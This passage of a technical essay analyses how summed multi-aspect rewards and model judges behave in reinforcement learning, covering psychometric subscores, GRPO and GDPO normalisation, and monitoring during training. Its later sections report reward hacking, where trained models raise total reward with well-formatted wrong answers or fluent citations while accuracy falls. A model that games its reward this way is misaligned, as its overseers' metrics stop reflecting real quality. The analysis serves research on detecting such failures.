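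Sinharay and colleagues also warn that average subscores may not add information to the average total. Averaging over many candidates cancels much of the error, but the average subscores for different colleges may differ very little, or may all follow the average total. An auditor who wants to compare average harmlessness across several versions of a policy should apply the criterion to those averages, because a result for individual responses may not hold for them.

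### The case for the sum

Totals often predict subscores better than the subscores themselves do, so the sum may deserve more respect. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* (Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, 2024) defends the sum against psychometricians who would replace it with more elaborate models.

Their main result concerns tests in which one hidden quality, such as spatial ability, explains the answers to all the questions. People with higher sums have more of this quality on average, provided that more of it never makes a correct answer less likely and that the answers are otherwise independent of each other. This holds whatever the exact relationship between the quality and each answer. Under the stricter assumptions of the Rasch model, knowing which questions someone got right adds no information about the quality beyond the sum.

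Sijtsma and colleagues also point out that classical test theory, which provides the usual reliability formulas, does not require the parts of a test to measure the same thing. This justifies the earlier calculation of the composite's reliability. They argue that the value of a sum ultimately depends on how well it predicts things that matter in practice.

McNeish and Wolf (2020), in *Thinking twice about sum scores*, argue that adding up scores amounts to using a statistical model, which researchers should have to justify like any other. The model assumes that every item reflects the same quality equally strongly and with the same amount of error. Their example uses the scores of 301 people on six short tests, three of language and three of speed. When they fitted a model that allowed the tests to differ in error and in how strongly they reflected the quality, its scores shared only 76%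 of their variance with the plain sums. Two people with the same sum could get quite different scores from the model, depending on which tests they had done well on.

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. In *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* (2024), McNeish accepts the mathematics but notes that the ordering guarantee "breaks down quickly" when a test measures several qualities. Sijtsma and colleagues reply in their *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* (2024) that responsible users must often show that a suitable model fits before relying on a sum, although some sums predict usefully without such a model.

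For rewards, the defence works best within a single aspect. If a rubric has 20 criteria for harmlessness, the designer presumably wants them all to measure one quality, and can check whether they do. A weighted sum of accuracy, harmlessness and approval instead expresses what the designer wants from a response. These aspects are not symptoms of one hidden quality, and nobody claims they are, so McNeish and Wolf's objection has less force against their sum. But the designer also loses the ordering guarantee. In the running example, a higher composite goes with slightly lower true harmlessness.

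### Whether model judges tell aspects apart

Haberman's calculation treats the errors in different subscores as independent. When one judge scores every aspect, a halo effect can correlate those errors and lead the auditor to discard a useful score.

With independent errors, the sum of the accuracy and helpfulness scores had a PRMSE of 0.83 for true accuracy, higher than the accuracy score's 0.80. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the true levels have less in common than the observed correlation of 0.7 suggests, and the sum's PRMSE is only 0.72. In that case the accuracy score has added value, but an auditor who assumed independent errors would conclude that it was redundant.

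#### Five criteria that moved together

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four model judges compared answers with those of a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, and Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges could not meaningfully separate the criteria. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of model judges, also warns that such judges often confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance.

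The correlations alone can't prove this, because the answers may really have been good or bad on every criterion. The models in the comparison ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, and even a perfect judge would probably have rated OPT-125m lower on most criteria. Responses from a single policy to a single prompt differ much less, so their scores could be far less correlated.

Safety was a particular problem, with GPT-3.5 Turbo giving no usable safety score in 33% of comparisons, often because it marked the criterion as not applicable. A reward designer would have to decide what to add to the sum in these cases, and adding a neutral score could make a missing measurement look like an average one.

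Feuer and colleagues also tried to predict each judge's overall verdict from its five separate scores. Even an equation with squared and interaction terms left 26% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 52% for QwQ-32B with reasoning, and 87% or more for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. They interpret this as failure to follow the rubric. But some of the unexplained variance may come from the instructions, which told judges to decide for each question how much each criterion should matter. A single equation can't capture weights that change between questions. DeepSeek's judge also failed to give usable scores in 13% to 17% of these comparisons, and the benchmark treats such failures as "no preference". Still, a designer who wants a particular weighted sum should collect the separate scores and add them up, because a judge's overall verdict may be quite different from that sum.

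When Feuer and colleagues scored one criterion at a time, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of models stayed mostly the same. They take this as a sign that joint scoring did not cause the problems. This conclusion seems too strong, since models can keep their ranks while the scores for individual answers become more distinct. They also tested only correctness, conciseness and style this way, not safety.

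#### Agreement on the total but not on its parts

Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *ValueBlindBench*, had three model judges score the reasons that four AI trading agents gave for 1,000 rounds of investment decisions. They measured agreement between judges with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They decided in advance to publish a claim only if kappa was at least 0.4. The overall score passed, at 0.72, and so did five of its six dimensions.

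| Dimension | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|
| Action coherence | 0.94 |
| Risk alignment | 0.88 |
| Handling of uncertainty | 0.79 |
| Position sizing | 0.76 |
| Use of information | 0.60 |
| Awareness of constraints | 0.20 |

The last of the six dimensions, whether an agent respects its limits on cash, exposure and borrowing, is the closest to a safety criterion. An auditor who checked only the overall agreement would have approved claims about all six.

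Vague wording seems to have contributed to the disagreement between judges. Chang and colleagues rewrote the instructions for that dimension so that top marks required explicit arithmetic on cash, positions and borrowing. GPT-5.5 then rescored 120 of the cases. The average score fell by 0.42 points on the five-point scale, the scores became more spread out, and an agent based on Alibaba's Qwen replaced one based on Claude at the top. Chang and colleagues did not have the other judges rescore the cases, so they don't know whether agreement improved.

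Agreement between the judges doesn't show that they are right, either. Chang and colleagues also inserted 50 explanations that were correct but very short and 50 that were long, confident and wrong. The short ones averaged 1.54 out of 5 and the wrong ones 1.44, compared with 4.35 for ordinary explanations. Someone who saw only these totals could not have told which explanations were wrong and which were correct but short.

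#### A better test of distinctness

Model judges can score separate dimensions well. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used three judges to assess whether a proposed law was memorised, whether it was valid and how good its structure was, with one judge for each question. On a sample labelled by five experts, the judges' agreement with the experts was 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84, within the range of the experts' agreement with each other on each dimension. Narrow definitions and a separate judge for each dimension may explain the difference from Arena-Hard Auto, but nobody has compared the two designs on the same responses.

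An auditor can distinguish a judge's general impression from a real correlation by changing one aspect of a response and leaving the rest alone. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) applies this idea to claims. A good judge should keep its verdict when an edit preserves the meaning and change it when a small edit alters what matters. All seven judges in the study were worse at detecting edits that strengthened a claim's commitment than edits that extended it to more cases, even though their verdicts were very stable under harmless edits.

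To test a reward, the auditor could insert a wrong date into a harmless answer and have the judge score it again. The accuracy score should fall and the harmlessness score should stay the same. If both fall, the judge is mixing up accuracy and harmlessness. The auditor can then do the reverse by adding a dangerous but accurate instruction.

### Why training can make a redundant score useful

An aspect's added value depends on both the judge and the sampled responses. As Zhu emphasises, reliability falls when responses become more alike, and training on the sum changes how much responses vary and how their aspects correlate.

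Suppose a designer finds that the accuracy score adds no information to the sum of accuracy and helpfulness, as in the example with independent errors. The designer keeps the 10% of responses with the highest sums, trains the model to produce responses like them, and scores the new responses. We can calculate what happens if the original scores follow a normal distribution and the new responses match the selected ones.

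| | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between true accuracy and true helpfulness | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| PRMSE of the accuracy score | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| PRMSE of the sum | 0.83 | 0.53 |

The accuracy score now has added value, although the judge and the weights are the same as before. A response that is mediocre in either accuracy or helpfulness can reach the top tenth only if it is unusually good in the other, so selection weakens the correlation that made the accuracy score redundant. Both predictions also get worse, because the remaining responses differ less in their true accuracy.

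Other kinds of training need not have this effect. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and an update multiplies each response's probability by exp(εR), as in the earlier analysis of the first training step. The averages then rise but the covariances stay the same, so the accuracy score would remain redundant.

A real policy can also learn to write responses that were rare or absent in the original sample. Accuracy and helpfulness may correlate at first because the model's better answers are both correct and detailed. If the policy then learns to invent details that raise the helpfulness score more than they lower the accuracy score, the sum will rise as accuracy falls. Chang and colleagues warn that models may also tailor their explanations to a rubric once its contents are public. Feuer and colleagues caution that a change in the models or questions can make a judge's criteria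 invalid. This applies here because a trained policy is in effect a new model.

An auditor should therefore repeat the calculation on fresh responses as training proceeds, and keep scoring aspects that looked redundant at the start.

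## Find responses that differ but receive the same reward

The dangerous response (9, 2, 9) and the decent response (7, 7, 6.5) have the same composite, so training rewards them equally. An auditor needs to know how much variation between responses the sum leaves out and whether that variation matters. The auditor can measure the first from the scores, but the second requires human judgment. This section derives the two diagnostics below.

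### How much of the profile the sum carries

An aspect's squared part–whole correlation is the share of its variance that a straight-line prediction from the composite accounts for. Averaging these shares over all K aspects gives the mean squared part–whole correlation:

[Corr(r₁, R)² + … + Corr(r_K, R)²] / K

In the running example, this is (0.565 + 0.001 + 0.601) / 3 ≈ 0.39. If we rescale the three aspects to a variance of 1 each, the composite accounts for 39% of their total variance. The same figure applies to GRPO's advantages within a group.

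The other 61% is variation among responses with the same composite. If the scores follow a normal distribution, these responses have a standard deviation of 0.66 on accuracy, compared with 1 for all responses, and 1.9 on approval, compared with 3. On harmlessness the standard deviation is still 0.5, so we can learn almost nothing from the composite about how harmless a response is.

The figure of 39% is close to the maximum of 44% that any weighted sum of these three aspects could carry. That maximum depends on how strongly the aspects correlate. If they were uncorrelated, every weighted sum would carry exactly a third. If they correlated perfectly and positively, every sum with positive weights would carry everything. A low figure is therefore a sign that the aspects are distinct, and is not in itself evidence of bad weights.

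The average can also fall when the composite accounts for more of the variance in an aspect it had almost missed. Suppose the designer standardises the three aspects before applying the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Olaleye and colleagues give the covariance of such a sum with any one aspect as that aspect's weight, plus each other aspect's weight times its correlation with that aspect. For harmlessness this is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.29, and dividing its square by the sum's variance of 0.414 gives 0.20. The composite now accounts for 20% of the variance in harmlessness, up from almost none, yet the mean falls from 0.39 to 0.36 because the composite accounts for much less of the variance in approval. An auditor should therefore report the separate values next to the mean.

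### Asking people about tied responses

The statistic treats all lost variation alike. If a response gains two points of accuracy and loses five of approval, the composite doesn't change, and the designer may have intended that. An auditor could test whether the sum discards a trade-off that matters by taking pairs of responses to the same prompt with nearly equal composites and asking people which response in each pair is better. Nobody appears to have tried this on a summed reward.

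Two composites can be treated as practically equal if they differ by less than the standard error of their difference. In the running example, the composite has an error variance of 0.097, so that standard error is √(2 × 0.097) ≈ 0.44. If the composites follow a normal distribution, about 29% of pairs differ by less than this. A group of 16 responses contains 120 pairs, so around 35 would qualify. Many of these will also have similar profiles, so the auditor should choose the pairs whose profiles differ most.

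A ratio from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, can help with the search. They normalise each aspect separately within the group, multiply it by its weight, and divide the size of the total by the sum of the sizes of its parts:

|w₁A₁ + … + w_K A_K| / (|w₁A₁| + … + |w_K A_K|)

The ratio is 1 if all the aspects push in the same direction and 0 if they cancel completely. In the earlier group of four responses, the dangerous one has the lowest ratio, 0.36. A low ratio means little for a response that is close to average on everything, so the auditor should also check that the parts are large.

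The people who compare the responses should not see the scores, and the order should be random. Reward models are usually built on the assumption that people are equally likely to prefer either of two responses with the same reward, regardless of how the responses differ on each aspect. Suppose that people choose the safer response in 70 of 100 tied pairs. An even split has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so this result is four standard errors away, and the sum evidently undervalues harmlessness. The 100 pairs should come from different prompts, because 100 people's judgements of one pair would show only how people judge that pair.

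A very low harmlessness score is often partly due to scoring error, so a pair of responses that the auditor picked for that score may not really be tied. The simplest precaution is to score the chosen responses again and drop the pairs whose new composite scores differ.

The preferences also need interpreting. If people favour the safer response at every level of harmlessness, a larger weight on harmlessness might be enough. If they favour it only when the other response falls below some level, no fixed weight can express what they want. They may also be responding to an aspect missing from the profile, such as clarity. An even split isn't conclusive either, since half the judges may always choose the safer response and the other half the more popular one. Ordinary users judging a flattering but dangerous answer might reproduce the approval score, so judging harmlessness requires people who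 can recognise the danger.

### Loss from adding and loss from normalising

Identical advantages can arise when the scores are added or when the totals are normalised within a group. An auditor who finds them should work out which step caused them, because changing the normalisation cannot recover differences between scores that the designer's weights have already cancelled.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two responses to a prompt and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, so each response's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71 (they divide by one less than the number of responses), so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the distances from the mean and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages don't change.

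Their alternative is GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. It normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results using the designer's weights, then normalises the sums across the whole batch of prompts. The table leaves out the last step, but this doesn't change which advantages are equal.

| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | GDPO |
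|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Equal totals | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GRPO produces two distinct sets of advantages and GDPO produces three. Liu and colleagues argue that when the alternative fails both checks, a response that passes both should get a stronger signal than one that passes only one. That seems reasonable, but the distinction is lost in normalising the rewards, not in adding them, since the totals 1 and 2 still differ. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that dividing by the standard deviation in a group of two keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. A single reward with the values 0, 1 and 2 would have the same problem.

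The loss also affects how much each prompt counts. GRPO still ranks the two responses in each group correctly, but its advantages no longer show that one prompt produced a bigger difference than another. The squared advantages average 1 in every group whose totals vary, whether the aspects agree or conflict. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves that normalising each aspect separately, with weights that add up to 1, gives a smaller average unless all the aspects correlate perfectly. GDPO thus preserves information about how far the aspects agree on a prompt.

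The last row of the table shows that adding rewards loses information. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* that the profiles (1, 0) and (0, 1) become indistinguishable under equal weights. GDPO doesn't separate them either. The first response gets 0.71 for one reward and −0.71 for the other, and the second gets the reverse, so both total zero.

#### Counting distinct advantages

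Liu and colleagues also plot the number of distinct sets of advantages for larger groups and for more rewards. GDPO gives more distinct sets, and the gap grows with both. The smallest cases for two equally weighted pass-or-fail rewards are easy to count by hand, and the counts below ignore the order of the responses.

| Responses in the group | Possible sets of profiles | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
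|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 35 | 7 | 10 | 14 |

With two or three responses, GDPO preserves no more distinctions than GRPO without the division. With four, it preserves more, but it still reduces 35 sets of profiles to 14 sets of advantages. Some of that reduction is harmless. If all four responses have the same profile, there is nothing to learn from comparing them, whatever the profile is.

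The count doesn't measure whether the preserved distinctions are useful, since a designer could raise it by adding the result of a coin toss to every reward.

### The three-response case

Liu and colleagues extend their argument to three responses that all have a total of 1. GRPO gives each of them an advantage of zero. They observe that these totals may come from the rewards r₁ = (1, 1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 0, 1), where each list now gives one reward's values for the three responses, and they write that GDPO "would yield non-zero advantages" here. We can check this:

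| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised r₁ | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.15 |
| Normalised r₂ | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.15 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The advantages for each reward are non-zero, but GDPO trains on their sum, which is zero for every response. Because r₂ = 1 − r₁, the two rewards have the same standard deviation and opposite distances from their means, so they cancel once normalised. Normalising over the batch doesn't help, because the advantages in every group already average zero. This step therefore only rescales them, and the zeros stay zero. The example shows that normalising rewards separately does not prevent information from being lost by adding them. *GD²PO* objects more generally that GDPO's final sum still lets opposing advantages cancel. The GD²PO ratio is 0 for all three responses.

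Unequal weights would break the tie under GRPO as well as GDPO. If r₁ has a weight of 2 and r₂ a weight of 1, the totals are 2, 2 and 1. Both methods then give the responses advantages of 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 before GDPO's batch step.

#### Breaking a tie in the wrong direction

Separate normalisation can distinguish responses with equal totals if the aspects have different spreads within the group. Whether it favours the better response is another matter. Applied to the earlier group of four, with the same weights and standard deviations that divide by the number of responses, it gives:

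| Response | Profile | GRPO advantage | Sum of separately normalised aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 2, 9) | +1 | +0.58 |
| B | (7, 7, 6.5) | +1 | +0.24 |
| C | (6, 6, 5.5) | −1 | −0.39 |
| D | (5, 7, 6.5) | −1 | −0.43 |

A and B no longer tie, but training would now reinforce A, the dangerous response, more than twice as strongly as B, the decent one. This happens because A's harmlessness score is so far below the others that it raises the group's standard deviation for harmlessness to 2.06, and dividing by this larger number shrinks A's penalty.

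In a group of four, a normalised score can't go below −√3, or about −1.73, and A's normalised harmlessness score is already −1.70. If A scored 0 on harmlessness instead of 2, its GRPO advantage would drop from 1 to 0.12, but its sum of separately normalised aspects would drop only from 0.580 to 0.575. This should worry a designer who cares about rare disasters.

In a more typical group, harmlessness varies less than the other aspects, so separate normalisation increases its influence, as MO-GRPO does. But when one response is much more dangerous than the rest, separate normalisation reduces the influence of harmlessness.

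Olaleye and colleagues prove a result that explains both effects. If we treat the standard deviations as constants and ignore the penalty for drifting, GDPO's update follows a weighted sum of the original rewards, with separate weights for each prompt. An aspect's weight on a prompt is its nominal weight divided by its standard deviation there. In the group of four, one point of harmlessness is worth 0.43 points of accuracy, although the designer chose 0.6, and this value would change on a prompt with different responses. Every such sum has its own ties, so separate normalisation changes which responses tie but cannot eliminate ties.

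### A nearly solved aspect keeps its influence

Dividing by the standard deviation has another drawback when almost every response already passes a check, because it gives the rare failure a large negative value. Suppose seven responses out of eight have the right format and score 1, and the other scores 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the failure receives (0 − 0.875) / 0.33 ≈ −2.65 and each of the others receives +0.38. (Liu and colleagues' published code uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger, and gives −2.47 and +0.35.) If half the responses had failed, each failure would have received −1 and each of the others +1.

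The squares of the eight advantages add up to 8 in both cases. *TRiMS* (2026), a paper on shortening the reasoning of language models, states the general rule that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the squared advantages add up to the number of responses, however many pass. So when even one response to a prompt fails a check that the model almost always passes, that check gives as strong a training signal overall as one that half the responses fail.

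This can reverse the designer's priorities. Suppose four of the eight responses are correct, and the one with the wrong format is among them. With equal weights, the separate advantages are:

- +1 for accuracy and −2.65 for format, or −1.65 in total, for the correct answer in the wrong format.
- −1 for accuracy and +0.38 for format, or −0.62 in total, for a wrong answer in the right format.

A plain sum would have given both responses a total of 1, but separate normalisation ranks the wrong answer higher. Wang and colleagues give a similar example, in which GDPO ranks a less correct response higher because the format reward is nearly saturated.

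The effect fades as the pass rate approaches 100%, because the check contributes nothing in a group where every response passes. About two thirds of groups of eight contain a failure at a pass rate of 87.5%, but only about 8% do at 99%.

For some aspects, the strong reaction is welcome. If one response in eight explains how to poison somebody, a designer would probably want it to get −2.65. But a safe response gets the same score if it is the only one in its group flagged by mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, about 28% of groups of eight safe responses will contain exactly one flagged response, and training will strongly discourage that response even though it is safe. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes the same point about graded scores: when the true differences are small, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies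 noise. Dropping the division improved both the quality and the variety of the model's responses with a learned reward, but made little difference with sparse rewards that contain no noise.

Olaleye and colleagues note that group size also matters. With four responses, the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward is 0.50 or 0.58 unless all four receive the same reward, so the weights hardly vary between prompts. With 16 responses, it can range from 0.25 to 0.52, and with graded scores it can vary far more.

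### What happened in training

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO by training two small Qwen models to call external tools, such as a search function, in a prescribed format. The format reward was 0 or 1. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and depended on whether the model named the right tools and gave them the right inputs. They trained each model for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four responses per prompt. They then measured performance on a separate benchmark, the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, and averaged the results over five runs.

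| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
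| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did best on both measures in both models, though its lead on format in the larger model was small. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to the distinctions that GDPO preserves. The variant without the division counts against this explanation, because it also preserves more distinctions than GRPO but never learned the format.

The different ranges of the two rewards probably explain more. Suppose two of the four responses score 3 on correctness and the other two score −3. Without dividing by the standard deviation, their advantages are 3 and −3. On another prompt, where all four responses are equally correct and only one has the right format, that response's advantage is just 0.75. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the 3 to 0.87 and the 0.75 to 1.5, so prompts where the responses differ only in format count for much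 more. GDPO also equalises the two rewards within each prompt, so it may have performed better because it gave format more influence. Separating the two explanations would require comparing GDPO with a plain sum of rewards that already have similar spreads.

Other researchers have since compared GDPO with GRPO on the summed reward. The figures are accuracy or pass rates in per cent, with the standard deviation over repeated runs where the papers give it.

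| Source | Task | Model | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GD²PO* | Tool calling, two rewards | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 51.5 ± 3.2 | 50.9 ± 6.4 |
| *GD²PO* | Tool calling, two rewards | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 ± 3.1 | 55.4 ± 2.0 |
| *GD²PO* | Tool calling, three rewards | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.8 ± 8.0 | 55.3 ± 2.6 |
| *GD²PO* | Tool calling, three rewards | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 ± 2.0 | 60.7 ± 2.0 |
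| Hu and colleagues | Coding, seven rewards | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Coding, seven rewards | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 47.3 | 48.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics, two rewards | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 33.2 ± 0.7 | 42.6 ± 1.0 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Mathematics, two rewards | Qwen3 4B | 39.0 | 13.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Tool calling, two rewards | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.4 | 60.1 |

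When the two rewards for tool calling were correctness and length, the methods differed by less than the variation between runs. With a format reward added, GDPO scored 4 to 8 points higher in the two models shown, but a third model, Qwen2.5 3B, scored about the same with either method. In coding, the methods scored almost the same at three of the four model sizes Hu and colleagues tried.

The mathematics results conflict. Both studies used one reward for correct answers and another for short responses, which is easier to satisfy. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, GDPO's responses stayed within the length limit 98% of the time, but accuracy fell to about half that of the untrained model. A second model, with eight billion parameters, did the same. But Liu and colleagues, who also tried making the length reward conditional on a correct answer, found GDPO more accurate than GRPO on all five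 benchmarks for their smallest model.

Separate normalisation alone doesn't seem to have caused the collapse. Jiang and colleagues also tried it without GDPO's final normalisation over the batch, and accuracy was 38.8%, almost the same as for the plain sum. The batch step may amplify the remaining learning signal. As more groups pass every check, more advantages are zero, so the batch's standard deviation shrinks and dividing by it enlarges the other advantages. Nobody has tested this explanation. Leaving the step out is not clearly safer. Liu and colleagues found that some runs failed to converge without it, and in Jiang and colleagues' tool-calling test with the 7B model, omitting it cut accuracy from 60.1% to 44.3%.

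Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that a nearly solved aspect can hold back progress on a harder one. They kept the separate normalisation but reduced an aspect's weight as its average score approached the maximum. In the experiment where GDPO reached 42.6%, this change raised accuracy to 49.9%, and the average response grew from 487 to 856 tokens (words or parts of words). The untrained model had scored 47.8% with 2,212 tokens. So under GDPO, the pressure to be brief had stopped the model from giving some correct answers that it could produce before training.

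## Track each aspect while the model is trained

The checks so far describe one version of the policy, and training changes the averages, spreads and correlations that they depend on.

### Why early measurements go out of date

In the running example, suppose training makes nearly every response popular, and the standard deviation of approval falls from 3 points to 1. The other standard deviations, all the correlations and the nominal weights stay the same. The effective weight of approval then drops from 0.55 to 0.15, while the effective weight of accuracy rises from 0.445 to 0.79 and that of harmlessness from 0.004 to 0.06.

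When an aspect is scored pass or fail and a share p of responses passes, the variance of its score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of them pass and about 0.01 when 99% do. In a plain sum, an aspect therefore loses influence as the policy masters it, and the harder aspects gain influence.

Easy aspects usually improve first. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) plots every reward separately for two models, one that reviews scientific papers and one that answers reviewers. The rewards for format and tool use reached their maximum within about 100 steps, while the total rose sharply. The total then rose more slowly, as the rewards for hallucination and for a component called POLAR improved. The separate curves also show that format could have added almost nothing to the reviewing model's early rise, because its format reward started at 1.49 out of a possible 1.5.

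This order does no harm if the policy goes on to learn the harder aspects. In *SAW* (2026), a paper on adjusting reward weights during training, a small Qwen model learned to call tools under three weighting schemes. All three schemes led to similar final levels of format and correctness, and differed mainly earlier in training.

A summed reward causes problems when the policy can earn the easy points in ways that make the hard ones less likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training, describes a reward that adds correctness to four terms for good conduct by an agent, such as keeping costs down and avoiding redundant steps. It warns that a model will earn the conduct points and become less correct, because looking like a good agent is easier than getting the right answer.

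### What to record

At each step, or every few steps if scoring is expensive, the auditor should record:

- the mean of every aspect;
- the spread of every aspect, both within prompts and across them;
- the part–whole correlation of every aspect, within prompts;
- the commonest profiles, with the share of responses that have each one;
- at least one behaviour that the reward leaves out.

Most of this tracking needs almost no extra computation, because the training run already computes the aspect scores. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) plot the means, the share of responses with one particular profile, and response length in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. We suggest adding the part–whole correlation, based on the earlier analysis of the first training step.

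The auditor can use the aspects' means to calculate how much each aspect raised or lowered the average composite. If the weights are fixed, each aspect's contribution is the change in its mean multiplied by its weight, and these contributions add up to the total change.

If an aspect's scores barely vary among responses to the same prompt, that aspect no longer affects training. The responses may be all good or all equally bad, so the auditor also has to check the mean. If the part–whole correlation turns negative, the next small update will tend to lower that aspect, even if its mean has not fallen yet. Estimates from a single step are noisy, so it is better to combine several consecutive steps.

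For graded scores, the auditor can mark each aspect as above or below its minimum and count the resulting profiles. Three aspects give eight possible profiles. Averages can't replace these counts, as the matched and crossed policies showed earlier.

The behaviour left out of the reward might be response length, or how often the model agrees with a user's false claim. Training doesn't reward it directly, so the policy is less likely to learn to game the measurement. If the designer later adds the behaviour to the reward, the auditor needs to track a different behaviour that is still left out.

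The auditor should also score responses to the same few hundred prompts each time, because ordinary training batches differ in difficulty. In a batch like DeepSeek-R1's, with 16 responses to each of 32 questions, an accuracy of 26% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points if all 512 responses were independent, but about 8 points if the responses to each question were either all correct or all wrong. Accuracy could therefore drop by ten points between two such batches because the second has harder questions.

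### A reward that rose while accuracy fell

Yuan and colleagues provide the clearest published example of masking during training. They used GRPO to train models on 10,000 mathematics problems with three rewards, each between 0 and 1 and each with a weight of 1:

- Accuracy is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
- Format is 1 if the response consists of a marked reasoning block followed by a marked answer block, and 0 otherwise.
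- Length is 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 3,000, where generation stops.

Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the average total reward rose by more than a third while the accuracy reward fell by almost two thirds. Subtracting the accuracy reward from the total gives the combined score for the other two rewards.

| | Step 35 | Step 40 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
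| Accuracy | 0.258 | 0.090 | −0.168 |
| Format and length together | 1.187 | 1.883 | +0.696 |
| Total reward | 1.445 | 1.973 | +0.528 |

Yuan and colleagues found that short, well-formatted wrong answers had come to dominate the model's outputs. Such an answer scores 0 for accuracy, 1 for format and 1 for length, for a total of 2 out of 3. A short, correct answer in the wrong format also earns 2, so the summed reward does not favour it over the wrong answer.

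The length reward is the same for 2,800 tokens as for 200, so it does not directly favour short answers. But a model that reasons at length may reach the limit before it closes the answer block, and then it can get no reward at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quick guess is right 10% of the time and always finishes, for an average reward of 2.1 points. Careful reasoning is right 60% of the time when it finishes, for an average of 2.6, and gets nothing when it is cut off. Careful reasoning then has the higher average reward only if it finishes at least 81% of the time. If accuracy were the only reward, finishing 17% of the time would be enough.

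Accuracy becomes hard to relearn once wrong answers dominate, because GRPO can reinforce correctness only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues used groups of eight answers. If all problems were equally hard, 9% of groups would contain no correct answer at step 35, and 47% at step 40.

Counting how many responses had each profile could have given an earlier warning. If we treat length as pass or fail, the averages at step 35 are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 59% of responses being (0, 1, 1). By step 40, we can infer from the averages alone that at least 79% are (0, 1, 1), but most of the accuracy has already been lost.

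#### The finished models

The masking was still there at the end of training. Yuan and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three sets of mathematics problems and averaged its scores, which were on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| After training with fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |

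This was a great success when judged by the average. A model trained with adaptive weights had a lower average, 66.8, but an accuracy of 60.7.

The choice of test problems can't explain such a large loss of accuracy. On the largest set, which has 500 problems, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 72.0%. On the hardest set, it fell from 26.0% to 6.8%, but this result is less certain because that set has only 30 different problems.

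The same thing happened in a task where a model answers questions from retrieved passages and cites them. With fixed reward weights, Llama 3.1 8B's citation score on one set of questions rose from 38.9 to 71.7 while its correctness score fell from 21.7 to 14.8. In one example, the answer in the passages was Rob Davies, but the model wrote a fluent, properly cited description of the Department of Trade and Industry.

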